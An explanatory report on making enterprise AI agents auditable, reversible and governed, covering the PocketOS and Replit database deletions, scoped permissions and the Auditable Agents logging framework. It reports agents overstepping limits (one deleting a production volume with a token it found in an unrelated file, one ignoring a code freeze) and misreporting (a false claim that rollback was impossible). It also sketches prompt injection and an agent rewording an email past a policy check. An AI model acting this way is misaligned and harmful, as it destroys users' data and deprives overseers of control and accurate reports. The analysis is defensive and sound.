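# Auditability, reversibility and human governance of AI agents in enterprises

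## What auditability, reversibility and human governance ask of an enterprise agent

An AI agent is a language model in software that lets it choose and carry out actions through tools over several steps. A chatbot can answer a question about an order, while an agent can also look the order up, correct the address and send a replacement. Companies now use agents in customer service, IT support, software development and some financial work. A chatbot's mistake produces a wrong answer, but an agent's can also delete a record or send a payment to the wrong person. Companies therefore require auditability, reversibility and human governance: people should be able to reconstruct what an agent did, undo its effects where possible, and make the consequential decisions themselves.

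Large firms in particular have moved past trials. *The state of AI in 2026*, by Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) for the consulting firm McKinsey, reports a survey of 1,719 people conducted between 4 May and 8 June 2026. At organizations with annual revenue of $1 billion or more, 40% of respondents said their organization was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organizations the share stayed at about 22%. The respondents came from 97 countries, according to a trade-press summary, IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. The large-firm figure is based on 595 answers, and the sample skews senior: of the 1,490 people who described their own use of AI at work, 1,078 were executives or senior managers. The results are therefore mostly managers' accounts of their organizations, not a count of running agents. The shares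 within any single function are also much lower, at 12% for IT and 3% for manufacturing.

Controls seem to lag. Deloitte, another consulting firm, reports that about 80% of the organizations in its survey lack mature governance for agents, such as clear limits on what an agent may decide alone and audit trails that cover the full chain of its actions. The figure is a rough indication at most, because "mature" is vague and consulting firms sell help with this problem.

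### How a refund passes through an agent

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to handle its support inbox. A customer writes that a lamp arrived broken and asks for her $80 back.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, divides an agent into a model, a harness, tools and an environment in *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026). The harness is the code around the model that gives it instructions, stores its state and controls which tools it can call. The shop's order database, payment provider and mail server are separate business systems that existed before the agent, and the agent reaches them only through tools.

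The harness first assembles an input from the shop's standing instructions, the customer's message and a description of each available tool and the arguments it accepts. It sends this to the model, which usually runs on the provider's servers. Handling the message requires looking up the order, so the model outputs a tool call, which is a structured request to read or change something in another system. For Claude, according to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the request has an identifier, the tool's name and an object holding the tool's input. The harness uses the identifier to match the result to the request.

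Nothing has happened in the order database yet. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The harness takes the request, runs the query and sends the order data back to the model. The model then produces a second tool call to refund $80 on that order.

A permission check belongs here. Before contacting the payment provider, the harness can test the request against fixed rules that specify whether this agent may issue refunds at all, whether it may do so on this customer's orders, up to what sum, and whether in the live system or only in a test copy. A scoped permission is authority limited to named actions, resources, environments and periods, and enforced outside the model. The payment provider can enforce one as well, for instance by issuing the agent a key that fails above a certain amount. A line in the standing instructions such as "never refund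 more than $100" is weaker. The model may follow it nearly every time, but if it once produces a request for $800, the instruction won't stop the harness from carrying it out.

If the request passes, the harness calls the payment provider, which issues the refund. The refund is an external effect, a change outside the agent's software. The harness passes the provider's confirmation back to the model, which drafts a reply to the customer. Sending that reply is a second external effect. The loop ends when the model returns a final answer instead of another tool call, or stops for another reason that the harness has to handle.

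A company has this control point only for the tools it runs itself. Anthropic runs web search, code execution and a few other tools on its own servers, and the operation usually finishes before the response reaches the company's application. The company can read what ran and what came back, but it exercised its control earlier, when it turned the tool on.

Anyone investigating an agent's actions later also needs to know which model version it used. A model version is a fixed set of weights, the numbers produced by training, that a provider serves under a given name. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the company never changes the weights or configuration behind an existing ID and releases every update under a new one. Some older models also have short aliases that point to the most recent dated snapshot, so a log entry with only the alias may not identify the exact version.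 The routing, safety classifiers and sampling code around the weights can still change under the same ID, and Anthropic acknowledges that these updates occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour.

### Three requirements that come apart

Auditability means that an authorized person can use stored evidence, called the audit record, to reconstruct what an agent did, in what context and under whose authority. An Infosecurity Magazine opinion piece on autonomous AI at work argues that logs should let a security team determine which agent acted, who or what started the task, what authority the agent used, which tools and resources it accessed, what it did and what changed as a result. The research paper Auditable Agents formalizes such requirements as five conditions.

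Reversibility is how far a company can undo or offset an agent's action. Restoration returns the affected state exactly to what it was, as when an administrator resets a database field to its old value. Compensation is a second action that offsets the first without erasing it, such as a refund after a charge. Some actions, such as sending a confidential file to a stranger, allow little of either.

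Human governance determines who may decide and who may stop the agent. The usual method is the sign-off, a recorded decision by an authorized person to allow one specified action. Anthropic's applications let users set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block", so an agent can read a calendar freely but must ask before it sends an invitation. Infosecurity Magazine says each agent should have a named owner with the authority to restrict or suspend it.

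An agent can meet any one of these three requirements and fail the others. If an agent pays an invoice to the wrong bank account, the log may correctly record the request, the approval, the account number and the time, but the money is still gone. In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, Devvret Rishi of Rubrik, a company that sells a "rewind" function for agents' changes, warned that bank transfers and actions "outside of your four walls of control" are harder to undo. His colleague Cassidy argues in *Why AI agent recoverability is vital for business resilience* that after an agent deletes the wrong records, knowing what it did does not bring them back. Both men have a product to sell, but their argument doesn't depend on it.

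The opposite case is just as easy to construct. A shop restores last night's copy of its customer database and never learns which agent overwrote the addresses, or on whose instruction. The data are back and the cause is still there. Something similar happens with whole deployments. University of Georgia's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* relays a survey by Sinch, a communications platform, of 2,527 senior decision-makers in ten countries. Of the enterprises they represented, 74% had withdrawn or shut down a customer-facing agent after launch, and in 16% of cases a trigger was that the company could not diagnose what had gone wrong. (Rolling back an agent in this sense means taking it out of service. The messages it has already sent stay sent.)

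A company can also have human control without reversibility or auditability. A supervisor may approve every outgoing email, but the company cannot unsend it, and if the system stored only the word "approved", nobody can show later which text she saw. Conversely, an agent that changes prices overnight may log each change and keep every old price, while no one on duty has the authority to switch it off.

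In practice the requirements affect one another, because a gap in one makes a gap in another more serious. When a company cannot guarantee that a change can be reversed, Infosecurity Magazine recommends stricter approval thresholds, a simulation, or execution in stages before the change goes through. So the shop might let its agent correct addresses on its own, since the old address is easy to keep, but have it ask a person about large refunds.

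### What carries over from employees and software

Companies asked for most of this long before they had agents. Under segregation of duties (or separation of duties), a company divides a task among several people so that no one can abuse it without colluding with someone else. For example, the clerk who enters a supplier's invoice does not also release the payment. Truyo's *AC.L2-3.1.4* reproduces guidance on this principle from NIST, the US standards institute. Under that guidance, the principle also covers the controls themselves, so staff who administer access should not also administer audit functions.

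Change control does a similar job for software. Under the NIST control reproduced in CSF Tools' *CM-3*, an organization determines which kinds of change need control, reviews each proposed change considering its security and privacy impact, approves or rejects it, documents the decision and retains the records. NIST also describes dual authorization, or two-person control, for selected components. According to *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change*, changes to these components cannot occur unless two qualified people approve and implement them, and both are accountable. An auditor can later compare the retained records with the state of the system.

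Much of this applies to agents with little change. An agent that issues refunds should not be able to raise its own refund limit or edit the log of its refunds. Infosecurity Magazine explicitly recommends the second restriction.

The old controls fit agents less well where they assume that someone can know the steps in advance. A reviewer who approves an ordinary script approves more or less everything it will do. Avinash Rajeev of PwC told IT Brew that a script can use specified credentials, execute known steps, record who ran it and what changed, and write an "undo file" with the original state or the exact inverse operation. He would leave critical tasks such as database updates to scripts and use agents for orchestration and tracking progress.

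An agent works out its steps as it goes. In Anthropic's example, an agent is filing the receipts from a business trip when the expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent has no information about the cap, so it may pause and ask whether to fetch the expense policy from a shared drive before trying again. Nobody specified that step in advance. The same prompt may also lead to a different answer on another day, so a successful test is evidence of how the agent will behave later but not a guarantee. Reviewers can still approve the instructions, tools and permissions ahead of time, but they can only check the particular sequence of actions as it happens or afterwards. This makes the permission check and the audit record more important.

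An agent is more like an employee than a script, since employees also choose their own steps and sometimes do poor work. But an agent has its own weakness in how it takes in text. The model receives the customer's message in the same input as the shop's instructions, so an attacker can hide commands in the message, a technique known as prompt injection. The complaint about the lamp might contain a line that tells the agent to refund every order on the account. Clerks fall for fraud too, but seldom by following commands hidden in a customer's letter. Anthropic trains its models to recognize such attacks and monitors traffic for them, but states that these safeguards are no guarantee.

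Requiring a person to approve every action works poorly. Anthropic observes that users sometimes tune out repeated prompts, so its coding product offers a mode in which the user reviews and approves a whole plan before anything runs. Anthropic also trains its models to pause when a request is ambiguous. By its own measurements, Claude checks in about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt only slightly more often. This behaviour is useful, but it depends on the model, so an enterprise that relies on it has to check with each new version how often the agent asks.

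### Changing the model underneath

Model replacement means changing the model, or its version, while the surrounding application stays in place, and a company does not always choose the date. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before a publicly released model retires. Requests to a retired model fail. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic notified developers that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would retire on 30 November and recommended Claude Sonnet 5.5. The application may also need changes. Claude 4.7 and later models reject non-default values of "temperature", a setting that developers have used to make output more or less varied, and Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) warns that harnesses encode assumptions about what a model cannot do, which become outdated as models improve. Murphy (2026), in *Rein in AI agents and retest when models change, IT leaders warn*, lists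 model changes and agent permissions among the challenges that seven technology leaders named for 2027. On the day of the switch, some refunds will be open runs, cases that the agent has started but not finished, and the new model will have to take them over. Logs, scoped permissions, rollback and sign-off sit largely outside the model, so they might make the replacement easier, but they might also fit the old model's habits so closely that the company has to rework them too.

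## PocketOS and Replit, two deleted databases and the permissions behind them

Scoped permissions are enforced outside the model, and in two incidents they were missing or far too broad. In July 2025, a coding agent on the development platform Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze. In April 2026, another coding agent deleted the database of PocketOS, which sells software to car rental companies. Both agents had been given written instructions not to make destructive or unapproved changes. But both also had enough access to delete the live database, and no check between the model and the database blocked the request.

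### The PocketOS deletion, step by step

PocketOS rented its database storage from Railway, a cloud provider. Its founder, Jer Crane, ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the coding tool Cursor. According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent was doing a routine task in staging, the copy of the system used for tests, when it hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the virtual disk on which Railway keeps a service's data, although nobody had asked it to delete anything.

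That required an API token, a string of characters that a program sends with a request to prove its authority. The agent searched for one and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and he says he had no idea it could do more. The agent then sent Railway's API a single request with the token, the command volumeDelete and the volume's ID. The volume held the production database, which PocketOS's customers were using. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

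Railway's design probably explains how a repair in staging affected production. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* distinguishes a volume from a volume instance, which is the volume as it exists in one environment. The agent's request named a volume, not an instance. If staging and production shared that volume, deleting it would have removed the data from both.

Railway confirmed the main facts in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, where Abdelwahab reproduces the same request and says the agent found the token on the user's machine. The token was account-scoped, the broadest type Railway offers, and gave access to everything in the account. The API checked that the token was valid and ran the deletion immediately, as it would have for a deployment script.

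If someone had deleted the volume through Railway's dashboard, PocketOS would have had 48 hours to undo it. The API had no such delay, and another customer had already lost data because of this. On 13 April, that customer used the same command to remove one of two conflicting volumes and picked the one with the production data, according to *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), a post on Railway's forum. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. Railway later argued in *Changelog #0288* (2026) that a human hesitates before a bad command while an agent calls the next tool. That may be partly true, but antjanlaban's post doesn't mention an agent.

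Sources disagree about the date of the deletion, but 24 April is the better one. Crane published his account on Saturday 25 April and placed the deletion on the previous afternoon, so AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* (2026) and Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) give 24 April. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an entry in an international incident monitor, is filed under 27 April, the day Crane announced the recovery.

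### Backups, outage and recovery

The deletion also removed the backups that PocketOS could see. Crane writes that Railway kept them in the same volume as the data. Railway had warned in its documentation by February 2026 that wiping a volume deletes all backups. Another customer, tlonny, had earlier asked for a way around this in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*, because they often wiped test volumes and feared wiping a production volume by mistake.

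The newest copy PocketOS could still use was three months old. The company restored it, but on Saturday morning rental offices had customers at the counter and no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping them rebuild bookings from calendars, confirmation emails and the payment histories held by Stripe, a payment processor. Customers who had signed up in the past three months were missing from the restored database, but Stripe was still billing them.

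Railway recovered the newer data after two days, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) says the data came back "apparently in full", and Abdelwahab says the customer has all of it. The claim of a full recovery rests on Railway's statement and Crane's announcement. Accounts that followed Crane's first post are out of date on whether the data was lost. Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, described the loss of the intervening months' data as permanent, and the OECD's AI-generated summary still lists significant data loss.

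When Crane wrote his post, he had been waiting 30 hours for Railway to say whether recovery was possible. Several reports describe a "30-hour outage", but by the time he posted, his customers were already working again from the old backup, with large gaps.

Abdelwahab writes that the API's deletion cascaded to the backups and made them "look unavailable" in the interface, and that Railway keeps separate off-site copies in case a data centre fails. He does not say which copy the engineers used to recover the data. Crane was right that he could not reach a recent backup, but at least one copy of the data evidently survived the deletion of the volume.

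For a company that runs agents, the useful test of a backup is whether the credential that can delete the original can delete the copy as well. At PocketOS it could, as far as the customer was able to tell. Railway has since put a 48-hour delay on deletions through the API and delayed the deletion of the backups too. But in August 2026 Railway still warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and recommended logical dumps, which are exported copies of a database's contents, as protection against that case. A dump can go to a different provider, under an account whose credentials never touch the agent's machine. (Location is only one condition for a snapshot to count as recovery.)

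### Replit and the code freeze

Replit supplied the harness, the database and the hosting, whereas at PocketOS the harness and the database came from separate companies. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application on Replit and posting about it on X. About nine days in, he had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change the system. The freeze existed only as an instruction to the agent, which Lemkin says he repeated in capital letters.

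The agent ran a database command anyway. By Lemkin's account, it wiped live records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. When he asked about rolling the database back, the agent said this was impossible because it had destroyed every version. Lemkin tried the rollback, and it worked. He later complained that Replit gave him no way to enforce a freeze.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable in a post on X and announced several changes. Replit began separating development databases from production databases automatically. It also started work on a planning and chat mode in which the agent would not change code, and on an update that would make the agent search Replit's documentation. Masad also pointed out that users could already restore a whole project from backup with one click.

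Separating the databases matters most here, because an agent working in development then cannot reach the live records, whatever command it produces. Better documentation only makes a good command more likely. A planning mode can enforce a freeze if the harness withholds every tool that can write. If the mode is mainly another instruction, the agent can ignore it, as Replit's agent ignored Lemkin's instructions in capital letters. Crane cites a December 2025 case in which a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in the enforcement of that product's plan mode.

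### What the agents' explanations are worth

Crane asked his agent why it had deleted the volume, and published the answer as a written confession. The agent stated that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not read Railway's documentation and had violated every principle it was given. Press reports repeated this widely, but The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* advises readers to be skeptical of the details because some came from the chatbot. Programmers on the forum Hacker News objected to the word "confession" because a language model asked to explain a disaster will produce a plausible explanation.

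The objection is sound. A model writes an explanation the way it writes anything else, from the text it has been given. If the commands and their results are still in that text, its summary of them may well be accurate. But the model has no separate record of why it produced a command, so any motive it offers is a reconstruction.

Parts of the explanation can be checked, and not all of them are accurate. The PocketOS agent quoted a rule that forbids destructive git commands unless the user requests them. Git manages versions of code, and a request to Railway's API is not a git command, so the rule did not literally cover the deletion, though the deletion clearly went against its purpose. Crane treats the quotation as proof that the agent knowingly broke its rules, but it illustrates at least as well how hard it is to list every dangerous action in prose. The Replit agent wrote that it had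 destroyed months of work, when Lemkin had been building for little more than a week. It was also wrong about the rollback, and if Lemkin had believed it, he might have given up on data that he could restore.

In the PocketOS case, Crane and Railway agree on the request, what the token could access, the immediate deletion and the recovery. The staging task, the credential mismatch, the unrelated file and the nine-second figure come from Crane's account. The only evidence that the agent expected to affect just staging is the text it produced. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

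### How scoped permissions work

Railway's *Public API Reference* already described project tokens in August 2025, and such a token works in only one environment of one project. Crane therefore goes too far in claiming that every Railway token is effectively root, with unlimited authority. Abdelwahab says that the right scope existed, but that the process of creating a token made it hard to see which scope to choose.

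But he is only partly right. Railway's tokens differ in where they work, and its *Public API* lists none that a user can restrict to a particular action, such as editing domains. A project token for staging would have kept the agent out of production. But the token in the file was for managing domains, and if those domains were live, Crane would have needed a production token. Nothing in the documentation suggests that such a token could change a domain but not delete a volume, so his complaint that he couldn't limit a token by operation stands.

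A tighter design starts by giving each agent its own account and credential, so that other systems can recognize its requests, limit them and cut them off without locking out a developer. In April, Railway's API could not tell the agent from Crane's scripts, because the request carried a valid token from his account. Workspace tokens, which cover everything a team shares, have a related problem. Railway explains that they authenticate as the workspace, not as any person, and advises customers to treat them like administrator access.

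Most agents also act for somebody, and the agent should not gain more power than that person has. This is delegated authority. In the notation of sets, the agent may do only what lies in

*user's rights ∩ user's grant to the agent ∩ company's limits for that agent*

where ∩ means "only what is in both". A developer may have the right to delete databases, but if she grants the agent access to staging logs alone, the deletion falls outside the overlap. Railway applies the first two terms to outside applications. Under the rules in Railway's *Scopes & User Consent*, the user picks the projects to share, and an application that requests administrator access on behalf of an ordinary member receives a member's access.

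OAuth is the standard protocol for such grants. The application sends the user to the service's login page with a list of the scopes (named sets of permissions) it is requesting. Once the user approves them, the service sends the application a one-time code, which the application exchanges for an access token. Railway (2026) added OAuth support in January. Until then, users had to create an API key with the right permissions and paste it into the other product. The scopes are still coarse, because Railway defines them by role (viewer, member or administrator) and each role covers many actions.

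An agent often has to pass a task to a second service, and handing over the user's original token would be careless. Under the internet standard RFC 8693, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (2020), the agent can instead present that token to an authorization server, optionally with a token that proves its own identity. The server can then issue a new token with fewer permissions for the one service the agent needs. In a delegation, the new token can name both the user and the agent acting on the user's behalf. If it names only the user, which the standard calls impersonation, the receiving system cannot see that an agent was involved.

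Short lifetimes limit the damage from forgotten credentials. Access tokens from Railway's OAuth login expire after an hour. When a user revokes an application's access, it can't obtain new tokens, but one it already holds may keep working until it expires. An expiry would probably have prevented the PocketOS deletion, because the token had been in a file since Crane set up his domains. It wouldn't prevent a deletion with a fresh token, since the deletion takes only nine seconds.

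Test and production systems need separate storage and credentials. Labeling an environment "staging" does not protect production if the two share a volume, or if a production token sits in the folder where the agent works on staging.

The last part is a policy check outside the model, like the one on the shop's refunds. Cursor's agent reached Railway through curl, a general command for sending web requests. If the agent is allowed to use the command line, a check in the harness that covers only that permission will let the request through. The check has to inspect the request itself or run at the service that receives it.

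Crane's own first demand was that destructive operations require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete, for example by text message. Several commenters on Hacker News replied that a confirmation step in an API would change little, because the agent would send the second request too, and that the remedy was to restrict permissions. Their criticism applies if the agent can confirm with the same token, but not if a person must approve the operation with a credential the agent lacks.

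### A narrow permission for the PocketOS task

The agent's job was to get something working in staging. A permission for that job, with an invented name for the agent, might look like this:

| Element | Setting |
|---|---|
| Identity | "staging-repair", with its own credential |
| Acting for | The developer who started the task |
| Environment | Staging only, on its own volume |
| Allowed actions | Read settings and logs, replace the staging credential, restart the staging service |
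| All other actions | Refused, including every command on volumes and backups |
| Files | The task's code folder, which contains no tokens |
| Network | Railway only through the company's gateway |
| Expiry | End of the task, or one hour at most |

Railway's tokens cannot limit the agent to the list of allowed actions, so PocketOS would need a gateway, a small server of its own between the agent and Railway. The gateway would hold the Railway token, check each request against the list and forward only those it allows.

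A narrow credential alone would not have prevented the deletion, because the agent deleted the volume with a different credential that it found. The permission must also limit what the agent can find and where it can send requests. Under these settings, an agent that meets the same credential mismatch may still replace the staging credential, which may well be the correct repair. If it looks for a token instead, the file restriction is the first setting to block the deletion, because the unrelated file is outside the agent's folder.

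Suppose someone has left a copy of the token in the code folder after all. The agent builds the same curl request, and the network rule blocks it because only the gateway may contact Railway. If the agent sends volumeDelete through the gateway, the policy check refuses it because it is not on the list of allowed actions. If the policy check wrongly lets the request through, Railway's own authorization check should still reject it for a production volume, because the gateway's token is valid only for staging.

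That last check would also have refused a deletion request made with a token that could only edit domains, without a gateway or any other change to the agent's setup. Railway does not offer such tokens, which is a good reason for Crane's demand that providers let customers limit tokens by operation. When Railway refuses a request, it returns status code 200, which on the web usually means success, and puts the refusal in the body of the response. A harness that reads only the status code could therefore report to the model that the deletion went through.

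### Where narrow permissions fall short

Permissions limit what an agent can do, but the agent can still make mistakes within them. The staging agent could install the wrong credential and break the test system. The shop's refund agent could send $80 to a customer whose lamp arrived intact. Antjanlaban evidently had permission to delete a volume and chose the wrong one. A fixed set of tools blocks other actions, but an agent can still misuse the tools it has. Abdelwahab therefore goes too far when he writes that the fixed set in Railway's server for agents means "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue." Mistakes within an agent's permissions call for a delay, a separate backup or a person's approval.

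Many older business systems recognize only employee accounts and service accounts shared by several programs. If an agent logs in as an employee, it inherits all of that person's rights, and the system logs its actions under her name. If it uses a service account, the log shows neither the agent nor the person who gave it the task. A company can put a gateway in front of the old system to enforce finer permissions and keep more detailed records. But the gateway must hold a broad credential for that system, and anyone who bypasses the gateway or breaks into it can do everything the credential allows.

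The rules also take work to write and maintain. Ten agents that each use five systems in two environments need a hundred sets of permissions. Somebody has to define each one, test it, and revise it when the agent's job changes. If a set is too narrow, the agent stops halfway through useful work, and the quickest fix is usually to issue a broader token.

Railway's forum has examples of that pressure. In *RAILWAY_API_TOKEN not Working*, jjao's workspace token failed, and a reply explained that the job required an account token. Another user, pascal, had trouble with a project token. When someone suggested an account token, he said he would rather keep a scoped one. Neither user was careless, since the narrower token did not do what they needed and the broad one did.

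Delaying deletion can also cause problems. *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments* describes an anonymous user who had deleted a service and wanted to reinstall it, but the old volume still counted against the account's storage limit for 48 hours. The user asked for a way to force the deletion. If Railway's API allowed this with any valid account token, an agent that found such a token could again delete a volume immediately.

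## The audit record and the five conditions of the Auditable Agents proposal

Outsiders know about the PocketOS agent's search for a token mainly from Crane's account. A good audit record would let an investigator reconstruct such steps without relying on the user's memory or the agent's explanation.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets out what an audit record has to contain. It first separates three terms. Accountability is the goal, and means that someone can determine whether the system followed the rules and who was responsible if it didn't. A system is auditable if it produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence to make that possible. Auditing is the work of reconstructing the system's behaviour from that evidence. Even excellent auditors can't do this if the system never stored the evidence they need.

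### An email sent at the second attempt

In the paper's main example, an enterprise agent reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it on behalf of an employee. The next day the recipient reports that the email disclosed information it should not have. The log contains the query and the sent email, and the run appears normal.

But the agent had first tried to send a different email. A policy check blocked it, the agent reworded it, and a person approved the second version. The rewording may have removed what the check objected to, in which case the complaint concerns something else. Or the agent may have changed the wording just enough for the check to miss the same information, and the approver never learned of the block. An auditor who has only two entries can't tell which happened.

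Nian and colleagues write the result of an audit as

*V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)*

where each of the five parts depends on one condition. The action under audit, *s*, requires action recoverability: the record must contain enough detail to reconstruct what the agent did, here the recipient and the text. The context, *c*, requires lifecycle coverage, meaning that the record includes phases such as the blocked attempt, the retry and the approval. The verdict, *ν*, is "comply" or "violate", and policy checkability is whether the record allows anyone to reach it. Responsibility attribution supplies *r*, the chain from whatever carried out the action back to the person who started it, in this case from the mail tool through the agent to the employee. Evidence integrity supplies *σ*, the guarantee that nobody has altered the record since.

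Any one of the conditions can fail while the others hold. A log may record every action and approval but not which agent delegated the task to which. A complete log may sit in a database table that any administrator can edit, in which case meeting the other four conditions gives little assurance. Nian and colleagues argue that other possible conditions either fall under one of the five or, like privacy, limit how a company may collect evidence. They do not formally prove that the list is complete.

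### Scoring a small log

The paper defines metrics for each condition, and an invented log for the email run can show how they work. Suppose the run had six relevant steps, and that reconstructing each one takes four fields: time, tool, arguments and result.

| Step | What happened | Phase | In the log | Fields kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent reads the customer's record | Retrieval | Yes | 4 of 4 |
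| 2 | The agent reads the order history | Retrieval | Yes | 4 of 4 |
| 3 | The agent tries to send an email and the policy check blocks it | First attempt | No | none |
| 4 | The agent submits a reworded email | Retry | No | none |
| 5 | An employee approves it | Approval | No | none |
| 6 | The mail server sends it | Sending | Yes | 2 of 4 |

The action coverage rate is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record at all:

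*ACR = 3/6 = 0.5*

Record fidelity is the average share of the necessary fields that survive, taken over the recorded actions only:

*RF = (4/4 + 4/4 + 2/4) / 3 ≈ 0.83*

Lifecycle phase coverage, the share of phases an auditor can observe, is 2/5, or 0.4. The gap burden, the amount of activity in the unobserved phases, is three steps.

The record fidelity of 0.83 doesn't account for the three missing steps, which is why the paper pairs fidelity with coverage. Both measures are averages that give every action the same weight, including the email that caused the complaint. If the two fields lost from step 6 are the arguments and the result, the log doesn't show who received that email or what it said.

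These metrics are also harder to apply to a live system than to an invented one. The coverage rate divides by all relevant actions, including those missing from the log, so a company needs another way to know what happened. It could compare the agent's log with the mail server's, or run test cases whose steps it already knows. Phases have the same problem, because a missing approval entry may mean that nobody approved the email or that nobody recorded the approval. Nian and colleagues suggest explicitly marking the start and end of each phase, but leave the measurement problem open.

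"Auditable Agents" formally defines a run as auditable if it meets a threshold on each of the main metrics. The company sets the thresholds, and the paper gives no guidance on how high they should be. A company could therefore call a run auditable at 95% coverage even if the missing 5% consists of payments.

### One missing field

Now suppose the company improves the log so that it contains all six steps with all four fields. The coverage rate, the fidelity and the phase coverage all rise to 1. The company wants to check three rules:

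- An employee approves any email based on customer records before it goes out.
- The email goes only to an address in the customer's record.
- The text that went out is the text the employee approved.

The approval entry holds the time, the approval tool, the request number and the answer "approved". An auditor can tell from the log whether the first two rules were followed. The third depends on what text was on the employee's screen, which no entry contains. The structural policy decidability rate, the share of rules an auditor can decide from the record, is therefore 2/3.

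The paper allows a third outcome for such a rule, "undecidable" (written ⊥), in addition to "comply" and "violate". The outcome is ⊥ if even one required field is missing from every entry that could have supplied it, because a verdict needs all the required fields. The third rule therefore stays undecidable whether the record contains one approval or a million in the same format.

The result is almost trivial mathematically, as Nian and colleagues more or less admit, but it means that a company should write its rules first and derive the log format from them, since it can't add the missing field to past entries later. An auditor doesn't always need that field, however. If no approval took place, the email broke the third rule whatever its text was. She could conclude this without the field, but only if she can trust that a missing entry means there was no approval.

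All of this applies to structural rules, which a program can check field by field. A rule such as "do not reveal anything that could identify the customer" depends on meaning, and the framework leaves checking such rules as an open problem.

### What one entry could contain

An entry for the sent email might look like this, with invented values:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Time | 5 October 2026, 14:03:22 UTC |
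| Run and step | run 4471, step 6 |
| Agent | support-mail-02, with its own credential |
| Acting for | employee 318 |
| Model version | the provider's full model ID, not an alias |
| Prompt version | support instructions, version 31 |
| Tool | send_email |
| Arguments | recipient, subject, fingerprint of the text, location of the stored text |
| Result | accepted by the mail server, with the server's message number |
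| Policy decision | approval required, under rule set 12 |
| Approval reference | approval 902, which holds the approver, the time and the fingerprint of the approved text |

A fingerprint is a short value computed from the text, so identical texts have the same fingerprint. The fingerprints in the arguments and in approval 902 match, which satisfies the third rule. The run number connects this entry to the blocked attempt. The model and prompt versions let an investigator check whether a failure began with a change to either, and they make old runs more useful for testing a new model.

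The harness or a gateway should write the entry, since it handles the actual request and response. If the model writes its own log, the log contains the model's description of its actions, which may differ from what it did.

In *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited*, Yu (2026) writes that developers apply logging inconsistently in current agent frameworks. Yu proposes defining the audit trail once and wrapping it around every function that acts, with one entry before the call and another after it or after an error. A developer who adds a new tool is then less likely to forget the logging, and if the harness crashes halfway through a call, the first entry still preserves the attempt. In Yu's short code example, however, that first entry stores only the time, the session, the function's name and the phase, without the arguments or the user. In the terms of Nian and colleagues, it would cover the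 action without making it recoverable.

### Protecting the record from alteration

Someone may try to change the log to hide something, and an agent with broad enough permissions could damage it by accident. Nian and colleagues grade a log's protection from level 0, where anyone with access can edit entries unnoticed, to level 3. At level 1 the log is append-only, so the system accepts new entries but blocks deleting or reordering old ones. The log is protected only as long as the system enforces this restriction.

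Level 2 is a hash chain. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any text into a value of fixed length, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same value. Each entry receives a hash computed from its own content and the hash before it:

*hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ∥ eᵢ)*

Here *eᵢ* is the entry, *H* is the hash function, ∥ joins the two pieces of text, and *h₀* is a fixed starting value. Suppose an employee edits entry 3 of the email run to hide the blocked attempt. The hash of the edited entry no longer matches the stored *h₃*. If she replaces *h₃* as well, the stored *h₄* no longer matches, because it was computed from the original *h₃*, and so on to the end of the log.

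But she can also recompute *h₃*, *h₄*, *h₅* and *h₆*, because the hash function is public and the calculation takes almost no time. If she can rewrite the whole log, she can produce a consistent chain with a false history, and an auditor who has only that chain will find nothing wrong. She could also delete the last two entries, which would leave a shorter but valid chain.

An external anchor makes both changes detectable. The company regularly copies the latest hash and the number of entries to a place that nobody with write access to the log can alter, such as an account at another provider or the files of an outside auditor. The rewritten log then ends in a different hash from the anchored one. The anchor is only a few dozen characters long and reveals practically nothing about the entries. It does not protect entries written since the last copy, so a company that anchors once a day leaves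 up to a day's entries exposed.

At level 3, the system signs entries or batches with a private key, and an outsider can use the matching public key to check that the key's holder produced them. But if the key is stored on the same server as the log, someone who takes over the server can rewrite the log and sign it again. The paper's scale has no separate level for an anchor, so whoever holds the key may still be able to rewrite a log at the top level. Signing an old log doesn't show whether it was altered earlier, since a signature can reveal only changes made after signing.

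None of these methods ensures that an entry is accurate. If the harness misreads a refusal as a success, as it could with Railway's status codes, the chain will preserve the mistake.

### The evidence behind the proposal

Nian and colleagues support their position with three sets of results, all obtained with tools they built. They acknowledge this and call for independent replication.

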